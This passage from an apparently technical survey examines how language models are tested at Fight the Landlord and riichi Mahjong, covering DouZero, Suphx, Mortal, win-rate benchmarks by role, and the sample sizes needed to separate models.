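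Softmax, whose ladder for AI agents also includes six-player Hold'em, runs an audit for collusion. It compares the equity (a hand's average share of the pot) that each pair of players surrender to each other with what they surrender to the rest of the table, and it flags apparent soft play and chip dumping. It reports these flags but never lowers scores because of them, so colluders keep their winnings. Every agent on the ladder is a prompt that the server sends to Claude, so several seats at one table may run on the same model.

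A player can be flagged for collusion without colluding. A timid player facing one opponent who raises constantly folds to that opponent more than to anyone else, and would look like an accomplice. Before concluding that two players are colluding, a tester should hide the players' names, replay the deals with different agents in the suspected seats, and check whether the lost equity depends on that particular pair or on their styles of play.

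### Playing each deal from both sides

Zha and colleagues use duplicate dealing, so each program plays every deal once as landlord and once as both farmers. The next table shows results over 10,000 deals, in which the landlord role was assigned instead of won by bidding. The rule-based program comes from RLCard, a free software package for card-game research.

| Player | Opponent | Wins as landlord | Wins as farmers |
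|---|---|---|---|
| DouZero | itself | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| Rule-based program | itself | 44.7% | 55.4% |
| DouZero | rule-based program | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Random player | rule-based program | 4.6% | 6.9% |

A tester needs such a table because 50% is the wrong benchmark for either role. DouZero's landlord wins 42% of games against DouZero's farmers, so a landlord who matches that rate is playing as well as DouZero, while farmers who win 50% against DouZero's landlord are well behind DouZero's farmers.

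The benchmark also depends on how the landlord is chosen. *AlphaDou* (Lei and Lei, 2024) presents a program that learned to bid as well as play. As landlord, it won 51.4% of games against DouZero's farmers when the role was assigned at random and 78.5% when the players bid for it, because players with bad hands then mostly avoided it. Landlord win rates from tests with and without bidding are therefore not comparable.

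Zha and colleagues observe that DouZero's advantage tends to be larger when it plays the farmers, and suggest that its two farmers have learned to cooperate. Part of that gap exists because farmers win more often anyway. A fairer comparison puts DouZero in place of another program on one side at a time. When it replaced DeltaDou, an earlier strong program, the win rate rose by 7.5 percentage points for the landlord and 9.6 points for the farmers. When it replaced the rule-based program, the gains were 42 points for the landlord and 36 for the farmers. These comparisons show no consistent special advantage in the cooperative role.

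In all these matches, one program plays both farmers, so each has a partner who thinks exactly as it does. To learn whether a language model can cooperate with anyone else, the tester has to vary the partner while keeping the landlord and the deals fixed. Write W(X, Y) for the farmers' win rate when X and Y take the two seats, M for the model and D for DouZero. Then

extra from pairing = W(M, M) − W(M, D) − W(D, M) + W(D, D)

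Suppose two copies of DouZero win 58% of deals, the mixed pairs win 50% and 51%, and two copies of the model win 47%. If replacing a DouZero player with the model lowered the win rate by the same amount whether the partner was DouZero or the model, two copies of the model would win 50 + 51 − 58 = 43%. The extra 4 points would mean that the model plays better with a copy of itself than its results with DouZero predict, perhaps because both copies read a pass the same way. Detecting a 4-point difference would take about 4,900 deals for each of the four pairings, or up to 240,000 decisions by the model. The harness can skip turns on which passing is the only legal move.

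### DouZero as a yardstick

DouZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples. After each game, it labelled every move with the final result and trained neural networks, one for each of the three seats, to predict the result of a move from the cards and the history. It chose the move with the best predicted result, except for 1% of moves, which it picked at random to keep trying new ones. After 30 days of training on four graphics cards, it won 58.6% of games against DeltaDou, which played about as well as top human players. In October 2020 it ranked first among 344 programs on Botzone, a Peking University platform where programs play each other.

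Testers use DouZero as an opponent because Fight the Landlord is too large for them to compute a model's exploitability. Even in a smaller game, they could not define a single farmer's exploitability without specifying its partner.

A score against DouZero, like a poker model's score against GTO Wizard AI, does not reveal weaknesses that the opponent never exploits. DouZero is no longer the strongest program, as Lei and Lei's program beat it in 59.7% of games without bidding and 61.7% of games with bidding. They also consider DouZero much weaker than human experts, which is hard to reconcile with its win over DeltaDou.

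Agreement rate, the share of decisions on which a player picks the same move as a reference player, can be a poor measure of playing strength. Zha and colleagues trained a network on 226,230 matches between top-league human players. It picked the human move about 84% of the time but won only 34% of its games against DouZero. DouZero's own agreement with the human players rose during its first five days of training and then fell sharply, while its results kept improving.

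### Bidding for the landlord's seat

Before play begins, each player decides from their 17 cards whether to bid to be the landlord, who plays against the other two. Under the rules that Lei and Lei use, each player in turn may pass or bid 1, 2 or 3 points, and each bid must be higher than the last. The landlord wins or loses twice the stake, and each farmer wins or loses it once. If everyone passes, the players deal again.

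Ignore bombs and other bonuses, and let s be the stake. A player with probability p of winning as landlord earns on average

2s(2p − 1)

If an opponent becomes landlord at the same stake s and wins with probability q, the player earns s(1 − 2q) on average as a farmer. When the alternative is a new deal worth nothing, bidding is right if p, the player's own chance of winning as landlord, is above 50%. When an opponent would otherwise become landlord and win 60% of the time, bidding is right at any p above 45%, because the player is likely to lose as a farmer too. If that opponent would win only 30% of the time, p has to be above 60%. The decision therefore depends on the other players' hands, and their bids are the only evidence of what they hold.

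Lei and Lei's program bids differently on the same cards depending on its seat. With 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 10, J, J, Q, K, K, 2, it bids 2 points in the first seat and usually passes in the second. In the third seat it bids 3, unless the first player has bid 2. In the first seat, it estimates that bidding 2 will lose about 3 points and that any other choice will lose more, and it predicts that someone else will outbid it. Lei and Lei add that the bid gives a possible partner some information about the hand, although nobody yet knows who the partners will be.

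When this program replaced a simpler one in the first seat, that seat's win rate over 4,000 games rose from 36.1% to 41.1%. More than half of the rise came from fewer thrown-in hands, since the seat's share of wins in decided games rose only from about 41% to 43%. The simpler program valued each hand without considering the other players' bids.

No published test appears to score a language model's bidding, and the tests described below assign the roles. A tester could ask the model for its chance of winning as landlord with a given hand, then estimate that chance using the method Lei and Lei used to build the simpler bidder. This means dealing the other cards at random 1,000 times, having a strong program play out each deal, and counting the landlord's wins. The estimate would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points, and comparing it with the model's answer would test the model's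 belief separately from its card play.

### What models do without training on the game

*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025, the newest with a published score at Fight the Landlord. They played against programs from Botzone sorted into levels. Level 0 plays at random, and a program at each higher level typically wins 70% to 90% of its games against the level below. A model moves up when it wins at least half its games against a level. The prompt gave the rules, the history and the legal moves, but no strategy advice.

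Li, Lu and colleagues report progress within a level as twice the win rate. Their results table labels these numbers as win rates, which cannot be right, because a model that won 84% of its games would have moved up a level, so the table below shows half of each number. A deliberate pass is one where the model had a card or combination it could have played.

| Model | Level reached | Win rate at that level | Share of decisions that were deliberate passes |
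|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 4 | 25% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 39% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 37% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 32% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 1 | 42% | 10.4% |

With 64 games per match-up, each win rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Gemini's lead of two levels is probably real, but the three models at level 2 are too close to rank, and DeepSeek may have missed level 2 by bad luck. Using the same 32 shuffles for every match-up makes the comparison between models fairer. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that it also eliminates luck, but 32 shuffles are still a small sample of deals.

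The rating combines games from both roles, so a model could earn it mostly as landlord. The passing rate does not measure cooperation either. Li, Lu and colleagues regard more passing as more strategic, but they note that it does not predict results, and Qwen3 did about as well as Claude while almost never passing. Passing on the partner's play can help the partner, whereas passing on the landlord's play may be patience or a mistake. Counting the two separately would be an easy improvement.

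One printed explanation shows the right kind of reasoning. Claude's partner had played a pair of aces, and the landlord, with two cards left, had passed. Claude also passed so that its partner would keep the lead and get a free play, as Ann should with her queens. We can't tell from one well-chosen example how often Claude finds such plays.

Older models did much worse. Wang, Bie and colleagues mainly studied models they had trained on the game, but they also tested models without that training against a rule-based program from RLCard. GPT-4o won 18% of its games, DeepSeek-V3 won 32%, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, won 18.5%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, won 8.7%, little more than the 5.7% that random play won against RLCard's program in a test by Zha and colleagues.

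### Learning from a million of DouZero's decisions

To find out how well a language model can learn card games, Wang, Bie and colleagues trained models on moves by strong players in eight of them: Fight the Landlord, riichi Mahjong, Uno, gin rummy, three forms of Hold'em, and Guandan, a Chinese game for two pairs of partners with card patterns similar to Fight the Landlord's. For Fight the Landlord, the teacher program, DouZero, played 200,000 games against the rule-based program. The researchers kept only the winning side's decisions, dropped those with a single legal move, and sampled a million of the rest. They turned each decision into a written prompt with the correct move as the answer.

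Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4 9B and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. The three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each took 11 to 14 hours to train on eight graphics cards. Each trained model played 500 games as landlord and 500 as farmers against a rule-based program. Llama won 82.4% of its games overall, Qwen2.5-7B 80.6% and GLM-4 72.3%. Larger Qwen models did better from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but the 14-billion model was the worst of all.

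The split by role shows where it failed. The last two rows come from Zha and colleagues.

| Player, against the rule-based program | Wins as landlord | Wins as farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 85.8% | 57.0% |
| DouZero | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Rule-based program | 44.7% | 55.4% |

As landlord, the larger model matched its teacher to within the margin of error. As farmers, it was about as good as the rule-based program playing against itself. Neither result can be seen in the 71% average, so every test of this game should report the roles separately.

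Wang, Bie and colleagues suspect that their filter is at fault, because when the farmers win, it keeps both farmers' moves, even if one farmer was responsible for the win and the other played badly. They did not test this by training on differently filtered data, and there are reasons to doubt it. When DouZero plays both farmers, even the less useful farmer's moves are DouZero's. The filter would have done more harm if it had also kept the rule-based program's moves from the games that program won.

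The stronger objection comes from the paper's second experiment, which trained the same kinds of models on 3.1 million decisions from all eight games. The mixture used the same filter and included only 700,000 decisions from Fight the Landlord, yet GLM-4 rose from 72.3% to 88.2%. If it did as well as DouZero as the landlord, it must have won about 89% as farmers. Larger Qwen models also beat smaller ones after mixed training. So winner-only data can teach good farmer play, and the filter cannot be the whole explanation.

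Training on Guandan may explain the difference. Models trained on Guandan alone won between 29% and 46% of their Fight the Landlord games, compared with 9% to 16% before training. They may have learned something about playing with a partner, or only which card patterns beat which. Comparing their gains as landlord and as farmers would help show which, because a landlord has no partner.

Training on a mix of games helped Fight the Landlord and Guandan but mostly lowered scores in the other six games, including Mahjong, with exceptions such as Llama at no-limit Hold'em. The training also damaged abilities unrelated to games. Wang, Bie and colleagues tried to repair this with 68,000 further examples, 60,000 covering knowledge, mathematics and coding and 8,000 from the games.

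| Score (%) | Llama: before | After games | After repair | GLM-4: before | After games | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight the Landlord wins | 15.5 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 13.1 | 88.2 | 87.4 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48.0 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 48.0 | 35.1 | 31.8 |
| Mathematics (Math-500) | 46.6 | 35.2 | 47.2 | 52.4 | 37.2 | 41.0 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 70.7 | 61.0 | 65.2 | 76.2 | 39.6 | 68.9 |
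| Following instructions (IFEval) | 74.7 | 74.3 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |

The repair left the card play almost intact and restored most of the coding or mathematics ability the models had lost, though not for both models in both subjects. Instruction following, which the repair data did not cover, got worse. A high score from a model trained this way is evidence that language models can learn the game, but only weak evidence about whether the general-purpose model could play well by reasoning.

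### Mastermind-Dou and the missing partner

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis*, trained Llama 2 7B to work through each decision in writing. Their model, Mastermind-Dou, lists its most promising moves, considers how the opponents would probably respond to each, and then chooses one. Another version answers directly.

| | Agreement with expert moves | Wins against the rule-based program | Wins against DouZero |
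|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 78% | 78% | 33% |
| Reasons step by step | 90% | 90% | 41% |
| DouZero itself | not applicable | 90% | 43% |

The 41% win rate is about as high as could be expected, because DouZero's landlord wins about 42% against DouZero's farmers. But each win rate comes from 100 games, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the improvement from 33% to 41% could be luck. The 12-point improvement against the rule-based program is better evidence that the reasoning steps helped. The model's full chain of predictions about the opponents was right only 39% of the time, which suggests the steps can help even when many predictions are wrong.

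Wang, Li and colleagues tested Mastermind-Dou only as landlord, so that a partner's strength would not affect the result. This is a sensible way to measure individual card play, but the landlord has no partner, so the 41% is not evidence of how well the model cooperates.

### Isolating cooperation

Coalition play is the least tested of the abilities researchers hope to measure with these games. No published experiment appears to vary a language model's partner in Fight the Landlord while keeping the landlord and the cards the same. The closest experiment uses a different card game.

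Romano Martinez and Roberts (2025), in *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO*, put a language model at a table with two copies of a rule-based program and told it to help one of them win. With a random player in the model's seat, that copy won 35.00% of games. They then tested four open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two kinds of prompt and playing 7,000 or 10,000 games for each combination of model and prompt. Llama 3.3 70B achieved the best result, raising the copy's win rate to 35.96%.

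Romano Martinez and Roberts report that this gain was the only one of the eight to be statistically significant (p < 0.05). Even if none of the models helped, the chance of at least one such result in eight tries would be about a third. A real gain of one percentage point would also be hard to interpret, because nobody worked out how much a perfect helper could add. UNO gives a helper few ways to help beyond playing cards that make another player skip a turn or draw. The models also had to choose without writing out any reasoning, and the experiment had no control in which the same model plays to win for itself.

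Endgames isolate cooperation in Fight the Landlord with less testing than thousands of full games. The tester can collect positions in which one play wins however the hidden cards lie, as Ann's 3 does, and pair each with a nearly identical position in which the selfish play is right. For example, suppose Carol has six cards instead of one, Bob has K, K, 4, and both jokers have been played. Bob has too few cards to beat 8, 8, 8 with a 6 attached, so Ann should play that and then go out with the 3. If she leads the 3 first, Bob plays a king, then the other king, then the 4, and wins.

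Ann's cards are the same in both positions, so a model that always leads low or always sheds as many cards as it can gets half of the paired positions right. Only a model that considers how many cards its partner and the landlord have left will do better.

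## Testing inference and defence in Mahjong

Suphx, the first program to outplay most top human players at riichi Mahjong, wins about as many rounds as the weaker programs it overtook, but it deals in (discards an opponent's winning tile) less often. Li, Koyamada and colleagues report that it dealt in during 10% of rounds on the Tenhou platform, compared with 11% to 12% for two earlier programs. Unlike a farmer in Fight the Landlord, a Mahjong player has no partner to help. The player must work out which tiles three opponents need, then decide whether to keep playing for a win or give up the hand and discard safely.

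### When to attack and when to fold

Each discard trades speed against value, because the hand a player can finish fastest often scores few points. In a last-round example from Li, Koyamada and colleagues, Suphx needed more than 12,000 points to avoid finishing last. One discard made a win easy, but for too few points. After simulating the round many times, Suphx chose a discard that made winning less likely but the hand valuable enough. It won the round and avoided last place.

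Declaring riichi makes a winning hand worth more and counts as a scoring pattern, so even a hand with no other pattern can win. The declaration requires a 1,000-point stake and warns the other players. The player must then discard every drawn tile that does not win, however dangerous.

Suppose Bob's hand would earn 3,900 points without riichi and 7,700 with it. He expects to win half the time if he stays silent and 40% of the time if he declares riichi, which warns the others. Staying silent earns 0.5 × 3,900 = 1,950 points on average, and riichi earns 0.4 × 7,700 − 0.6 × 1,000 = 2,480. If Bob is leading in the last round, silence may still be better, because any win keeps him first and riichi would stop him from defending.

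Now suppose Ann has declared riichi, and Bob can stay one tile short only by discarding a risky tile. Let d be the chance that the tile completes Ann's hand, L the points he would then pay, p his chance of winning the round if she does not win on it, and W the value of his own hand. Compared with folding, the discard gains him on average

(1 − d) × p × W − d × L

The table uses p = 30% and L = 8,000.

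| Chance that the tile deals in | Value of Bob's hand | Average gain from discarding it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | −1,120 |
| 20% | 8,000 | +320 |
| 5% | 2,000 | +170 |

This makes attacking look better than it is, because Bob will probably have to discard more risky tiles before he wins. But it still shows why the decision to fold depends on three estimates, and why a model can fold wrongly even if it knows exactly how dangerous each tile is.

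Suphx prepares for this choice early. In another published position, it kept a safe tile that did nothing for its hand, which most human players would discard, and discarded a more useful one so that it could respond to a later riichi without breaking up its hand.

### What a discard rules out

Suppose Ann has discarded the 4 of dots, and Bob holds a 1 and a 4 of dots. The furiten rule makes the 4 completely safe for Bob to discard against her.

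The 1 is nearly safe. If Ann held a 2 and a 3 of dots and needed one more tile for that set, either a 1 or a 4 would complete it. Since she has discarded a 4, furiten would bar her from winning off Bob's 1. The 1 can still complete her hand if she holds one 1 and needs another for her pair, or holds two and needs a third. If Bob can see no other 1s, 2s or 3s of dots, Ann's discarded 4 removes the danger from the 4 × 4 = 16 ways she could hold a 2 and a 3. That leaves only three ways to hold a single 1 and three ways to hold two.

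The 7 of dots also becomes safer, because a 4 or a 7 completes a 5 and a 6. But a 7 can still complete a 6 and an 8, or an 8 and a 9, so it is riskier than the 1.

A two-sided wait is a pair of neighbouring tiles that a tile at either end would complete. Each suit has six, from 2-3 to 7-8, which makes 18 in all. Suppose Bob assumes that Ann has one of these waits, with all 18 equally likely, and then sees that she has discarded the 4 of dots and the 4, 5 and 6 of bamboo. The 4 of dots rules out two waits, and the three bamboo tiles rule out all six in their suit, leaving ten.

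| Tile Bob could discard | Chance of dealing in, ignoring Ann's discards | Chance given her discards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of dots | 6% | 0% |
| 5 of bamboo | 11% | 0% |
| 1 of characters | 6% | 10% |
| 5 of dots | 11% | 20% |
| 5 of characters | 11% | 20% |

Discarding the 5 of characters becomes almost twice as risky, even though Ann has discarded nothing in that suit, because her other discards leave fewer possible waits. The real probabilities are lower, since some hands wait on a pair or a gap instead.

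If Bob can see all four 3s of a suit, he also knows that no opponent holds 2-3 or 3-4 in it. If another player discards a tile after Ann's riichi and she does not win on it, that tile is safe against her for the rest of the round, because a riichi player who passes up a winning tile cannot win off a later discard. A tile that is safe against Ann may still be dangerous against the other two opponents, whose discards Bob has to read separately.

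Visible tiles appear to carry information about opponents' hands. *Tile discard prediction in Mahjong* (Ebisawa and Okadome, 2025) cites a neural network that estimated all three opponents' hands from the tiles one player could see, more accurately than random guessing.

### Discards that mislead

Ann can exploit an opponent, Bob, who reads discards mechanically. Suppose she holds the 4, 6 and 8 of dots and will be one tile short of a winning hand after discarding one of them. If she discards the 8, she needs a 5, and if she discards the 4, she needs a 7. There are four tiles of each kind, so by simple counting the two choices are equally good. But discarding the 4 makes the 7 look safe to Bob, so he may discard one.

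A careful defender considers when the riichi player discarded the 4. If she discarded it early, Bob probably can't infer anything from it about her final shape. If she discarded it as she declared riichi, it may well have come from that shape, and the 7 is more dangerous than usual. A tester can therefore build positions with the same discards in a different order and check whether a model changes how dangerous it rates the 7.

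### Three players against one

After Ann declares riichi, Bob, Carol and Dave share an interest in stopping her, because all three lose points if she draws her winning tile herself. They cannot confer, but when one of them discards a tile and Ann does not win on it, the others can safely discard the same tile.

The alliance is loose because only the player who discards Ann's winning tile loses points for it. Bob would like to fold while Carol keeps taking risks to finish a low-scoring hand. If Carol wins, she ends the danger for everyone, and if she discards Ann's winning tile, Bob loses nothing. But if all three fold, Ann keeps drawing tiles while nobody else tries to win.

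The right play also depends on the scores. In the last round, a player far behind in fourth place loses nothing by dealing in and should keep attacking. The leader may deal into Carol's low-scoring hand on purpose, losing perhaps 1,000 points to end the round before Ann wins 8,000. Testers can give a model the same tiles and the same riichi with different scores and see whether it switches between attacking and folding.

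### Placement, penalties for last place and agreement

Points won per round are a poor measure of play, as an experiment by Li, Koyamada and colleagues showed. They trained one version of their program on round scores and others on each round's predicted effect on the final result. In a last-round position with a big lead, the version trained on round scores made a risky discard to try to win the round. The others kept the lead by making a safer discard, a tile that an opponent had just discarded.

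Average placement avoids this problem. In a four-player game, 2.50 means equal to the opponents and lower is better. Tenhou's own system also punishes last place. Its players hold grades called dan, up to 10, and the penalty for finishing last rises with the grade, from 120 ranking points at 6 dan to 180 at 10 dan. Third place neither gains nor loses any. A player's long-run level, called stable rank, is

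stable rank = (5 × first places + 2 × second places) / last places − 2

The table shows results from Tenhou's expert room. Average placement is a calculation from the published share of games in each position.

| Player | Games | Finished last | Average placement | Rounds won | Rounds dealt in | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suphx | 5,760 | 18.7% | 2.33 | 22.8% | 10.1% | 8.74 |
| Top human players, combined | 8,031 | 20.5% | 2.38 | not reported | not reported | 7.46 |
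| Bakuuchi (earlier program) | 30,516 | 22.4% | 2.40 | 23.1% | 12.2% | 6.59 |
| NAGA (earlier program) | 9,649 | 21.1% | 2.43 | 22.7% | 11.4% | 6.64 |

Bakuuchi has a slightly better average placement than NAGA but a slightly worse stable rank, because it finishes last more often. A low deal-in rate means little by itself, since a player who always folds rarely deals in and rarely wins. Suphx's low deal-in rate is impressive because Suphx wins at least as large a share of rounds as NAGA.

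Suphx learned from expert human games and then by playing against itself. To speed up learning, Li, Koyamada and colleagues let it see all the hidden tiles at first and gradually withdrew that information. Suphx's networks output only actions, so strong defence does not require a stated belief about opponents' hands.

Wang, Bie and colleagues report that LuckyJ, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, later also reached 10 dan and surpassed all human players and other programs. Neither program's weights are public, so researchers test language models against Mortal, a strong open-source program. *Text Is the Bottleneck* (Xu, 2026) uses the version believed to be the strongest available to the public, which has 10.8 million parameters and no independent rating.

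Mortal also serves as a reference player for agreement rates. Xu found that the human experts at Tenhou's top tables picked Mortal's first choice in 81% of decisions and one of its first two choices in 95%, so a strong player can disagree with Mortal one time in five. The agreement rate also counts a harmless difference in taste the same as a discard that deals into a high-scoring hand. In Fight the Landlord, DouZero's agreement with human experts fell while its results kept improving. The advantage of agreement rates is that they need few games, since 5,000 decisions, fewer than a model makes in 30 games, give a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

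Measuring placement takes far more data. A player as strong as its opponents has a standard deviation of 1.12 places per game, so the standard error of its average placement is 0.16 after 50 games, 0.11 after 100 and 0.035 after 1,000. By the formula used for poker win rates, distinguishing a true average placement of 2.60 from 2.50 takes about 1,000 games. Li, Koyamada and colleagues say that a reliable stable rank needs at least a few thousand games.

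### Language models trained on expert games

Wang, Bie and colleagues trained their Mahjong models on a million decisions by expert players on Tenhou, using the same method as for Fight the Landlord. Each model then played 50 games against Mortal. First to fourth place earned 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the table shows these scores converted to average placement.

| Model | Trained on Mahjong only | Trained on eight games | After repair of general abilities |
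|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.56 | 2.92 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.58 | 2.62 | 2.92 |
| GLM-4 9B | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.62 |

Wang, Bie and colleagues describe the Mahjong-only models as comparable to a very strong program. With 50 games, the 95% interval for Qwen's score of 2.56 is about 2.25 to 2.87, so the model could be better than Mortal or clearly worse. Llama's score worsened from 2.62 to 2.92 during the repair, which could also be luck. The number of games probably varied, because GLM's printed score of 1.33 cannot be an average of 50 whole numbers.

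Xu repeated the experiment in October 2026 on one consumer graphics card, with models of at most 2 billion parameters. The training data were 100,000 decisions from Tenhou's top tables, each described in a text prompt of about 1,310 tokens. Some models learned to copy the human move and others to copy Mortal's first choice for the same position. While rebuilding the original pipeline, Xu found that the published code keeps the moves of whoever was leading at the end of each round, whereas the original paper describes keeping only the game winner's moves.

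For comparison, Xu trained two board encoders, small neural networks that take the position as a grid of numbers instead of text, with a column for each of the 34 kinds of tile. Each player below faced three copies of Mortal.

| Player | Training decisions | Agreement with Mortal | Average placement | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | none | not reported | 3.90 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, copying humans | 100,000 | 74.3% | 3.03 | 100 |
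| Qwen3.5-0.8B, copying Mortal | 100,000 | 76.8% | 3.11 | 200 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, copying humans | 100,000 | 75.8% | 3.01 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, copying Mortal | 100,000 | 77.8% | 2.95 | 100 |
| Encoder, 2.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 80.6% | 2.85 | 1,000 |
| Encoder, 4.9 million parameters | 1.71 million | 94.7% | 2.51 | 1,000 |

The language models learned to play, since they finished almost a full place better than random, but all of them were clearly weaker than Mortal. Illegal moves did not cause this weakness, because all 74,535 of their answers were legal.

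The larger encoder matched Mortal. The 95% interval for its average placement is 2.46 to 2.57, and Xu's equivalence test rules out a gap of more than 0.10 places in either direction. But the encoder was trained to imitate Mortal, and a perfect copy of Mortal playing three other copies would average exactly 2.50. This result is therefore about the best that pure imitation can achieve, and it does not show that the encoder is stronger than Mortal.

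Results from 100 games can be misleading, as the two versions of the 0.8-billion-parameter model show. The version that copied Mortal, the better teacher, at first averaged 3.20, worse than the 3.03 of the version that copied humans, but the two had played different deals. When Xu replayed the Mortal-trained version on the other version's deals, it averaged 3.01. The two versions finished in the same place in 41 of those games and split the other 59 almost evenly, 29 to 30.

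Even with identical deals, the standard error of the difference was 0.12 places. According to Xu, 100 paired games therefore cannot distinguish differences below about 0.25 places from chance, and the true difference must be about 0.34 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,100 paired games, or about 190,000 decisions by each model.

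The penalty for last place can also change how models rank. Xu's secondary score gives 90, 45, 0 and −135 points for the four positions, with the last figure taken from Tenhou's penalty at 7 dan. The 2-billion-parameter model that copied humans had a slightly better average placement than its smaller counterpart (3.01 against 3.03) but a worse average score (−41 against −36), because it finished last 45 times and the smaller model 39 times. Both gaps are too small to show a real difference, so testers should choose their main measure before they see the results.

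### Weak inference or a poor description of the board

The smaller encoder agreed with Mortal 2.8 percentage points more often than the best language model, although both had the same information and the same number of training decisions. Xu's title attributes this gap to the text. Xu computed every number in the encoder's grid from the 36 fields of the text prompt, so the prompt contained every fact the encoder had.

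The comparison still leaves other explanations open. The encoder adjusted all its parameters over up to 16 passes through the data, while each language model made one pass and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The encoder also chose from a fixed list of actions with the illegal ones removed, whereas the language models had to write out their moves. Xu acknowledges these differences. On the same 100 deals, the encoder finished only 0.03 to 0.05 places ahead of the two smaller language models, which is well within chance.

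More data helped more than the grid did. An encoder that learned Mortal's first choices from 17 times as many decisions agreed with Mortal 91.6% of the time, up from 80.6%, although it also had a different design and nearly twice the parameters. Also training on how Mortal valued the alternatives raised agreement to 94.7%. Xu did not train any language model on the larger set. The models of Wang, Bie and colleagues, which were several times bigger than Xu's and trained on ten times as much data, averaged a placement of around 2.6 from text alone, against a different version of Mortal. Text may therefore be a handicap mainly for small models with little data, and Xu treats its effect on larger models as an open question.

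The input format matters to some extent. After the same training on human moves, the 0.8-billion-parameter model agreed with Mortal 74.3% of the time when Xu gave it the board as text and 68.6% when Xu gave it a picture. When the model received an encoder's output directly, agreement rose to 91.6%, slightly below the encoder's own 92.2%, so the language model had learned to pass on the encoder's choice but not to improve on it.

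The text prompt also gives the model information it would otherwise have to work out: the number of tiles the player still needs, the tiles that would complete the hand, whether furiten applies to the player, and the tile each opponent discarded when declaring riichi. It does not list the safe tiles, so the model has to infer them from the discards. Neither agreement nor placement shows whether the model makes this inference, because a network can learn that 1s and 9s are usually safer than 5s without considering anyone's discards.

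Pairs of positions can test whether a model uses an opponent's discards to choose a safe tile. Suppose Bob holds a 1 of dots and a 1 of characters and has decided to fold against Ann's riichi. Ann has discarded the 4 of dots in one version and the 4 of characters in the other. The safer discard is the 1 in the same suit as her 4. A model that always prefers one suit, or decides by the tile's number alone, gets half the positions right.

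The tester can separate reading errors from inference errors by running each pair in three forms: the ordinary prompt, the same facts in a table with a row for each kind of tile, and the ordinary prompt plus a list of the tiles that are safe against Ann. If the table helps, the model had trouble reading the description. If only the list helps, the model read the discards but did not infer which tiles were safe. If the model has the list and still attacks with a poor hand, its weakness is in deciding when to fold. Some positions should be ones where attacking is right, because otherwise a model that always folds would score perfectly.

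### Untrained models

Wang, Bie and colleagues also tried six models without Mahjong training, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models' average placements ranged from 3.75 to 4.00, about as bad as the 3.90 averaged by Xu's random player. All six scores are multiples of 0.05, which suggests only 20 games each. The harness replaces an unreadable answer with a random legal move, so some of the poor results may come from formatting errors. Before training, Xu's 0.8-billion-parameter model never produced a readable answer. The 2-billion-parameter model did, but it matched the human move in only 13.1% of decisions, compared with 14.4% for always taking the first legal action listed.

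Those older models also had trouble reading their own hands. The blog post *Mahjong* tested whether models from early 2025 could name every tile that would complete a given hand. OpenAI's o1 answered correctly 31% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 21%, and GPT-4o at most 9%. The task involves no opponents, so a model that fails it has trouble with the game even before it needs to infer anything about other players.

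The newest published results for untrained models come from the same Botzone ladder as the Fight the Landlord ratings above. Li, Lu and colleagues tested models from late 2025 under Chinese official rules, which require a hand to be worth at least eight points to win. The table shows each model's games at the highest level it reached.

| Model | Level | Wins | Draws | Losses | Wins as a share of decided games |
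|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3 | 25 | 6 | 31 | 45% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 2 | 14 | 15 | 30 | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 10 | 19 | 31 | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 9 | 20 | 34 | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 14 | 28 | 22 | 39% |

Gemini is clearly the strongest, and the three models at level 2 are too close to rank. Gemini was the only model that explicitly added up the points its possible hands would score, and it won with 38 different scoring patterns, compared with 28 to 33 for the others. The eight-point minimum made winning hard. Even against programs that play at random, DeepSeek won 11 games and drew 21, presumably because nobody finished a valuable enough hand.

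Li, Lu and colleagues do not explain how they count a win among four players. If a win means winning the round, equal players would each win 25% of decided games, and GPT-5.2 was about as good as its level-2 opponents. If wins are counted so that equal players would each win 50%, GPT-5.2 was much worse than they were. The test also reveals little about defence, because the Chinese rules have neither riichi nor furiten, and every loser loses points even when another player discards the winning tile.

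No riichi results appear to exist in English, Chinese or Japanese for the leading models of 2026. Mahjongo's *ai arena*, a page on a commercial site, advertises a riichi contest between ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, but a contest among language models cannot show how any of them compares with Mortal. A useful first test could be fairly small, with a hundred games against three copies of Mortal and about 17,000 decisions by the model. The standard error would be about 0.1 places, which is small enough to distinguish a model with an average placement of 3.0 from one that plays at random.

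## Scores after training, written guidance or access to a solver

GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI when it played unaided, and 5.7 when software classified its cards and looked up expert advice for it. Researchers also help models by training them on a strong player's decisions or letting them consult a solver during play. Each kind of help does some of the work, so the score depends on both the help and how well the model does the rest.

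### Training on a solver's decisions

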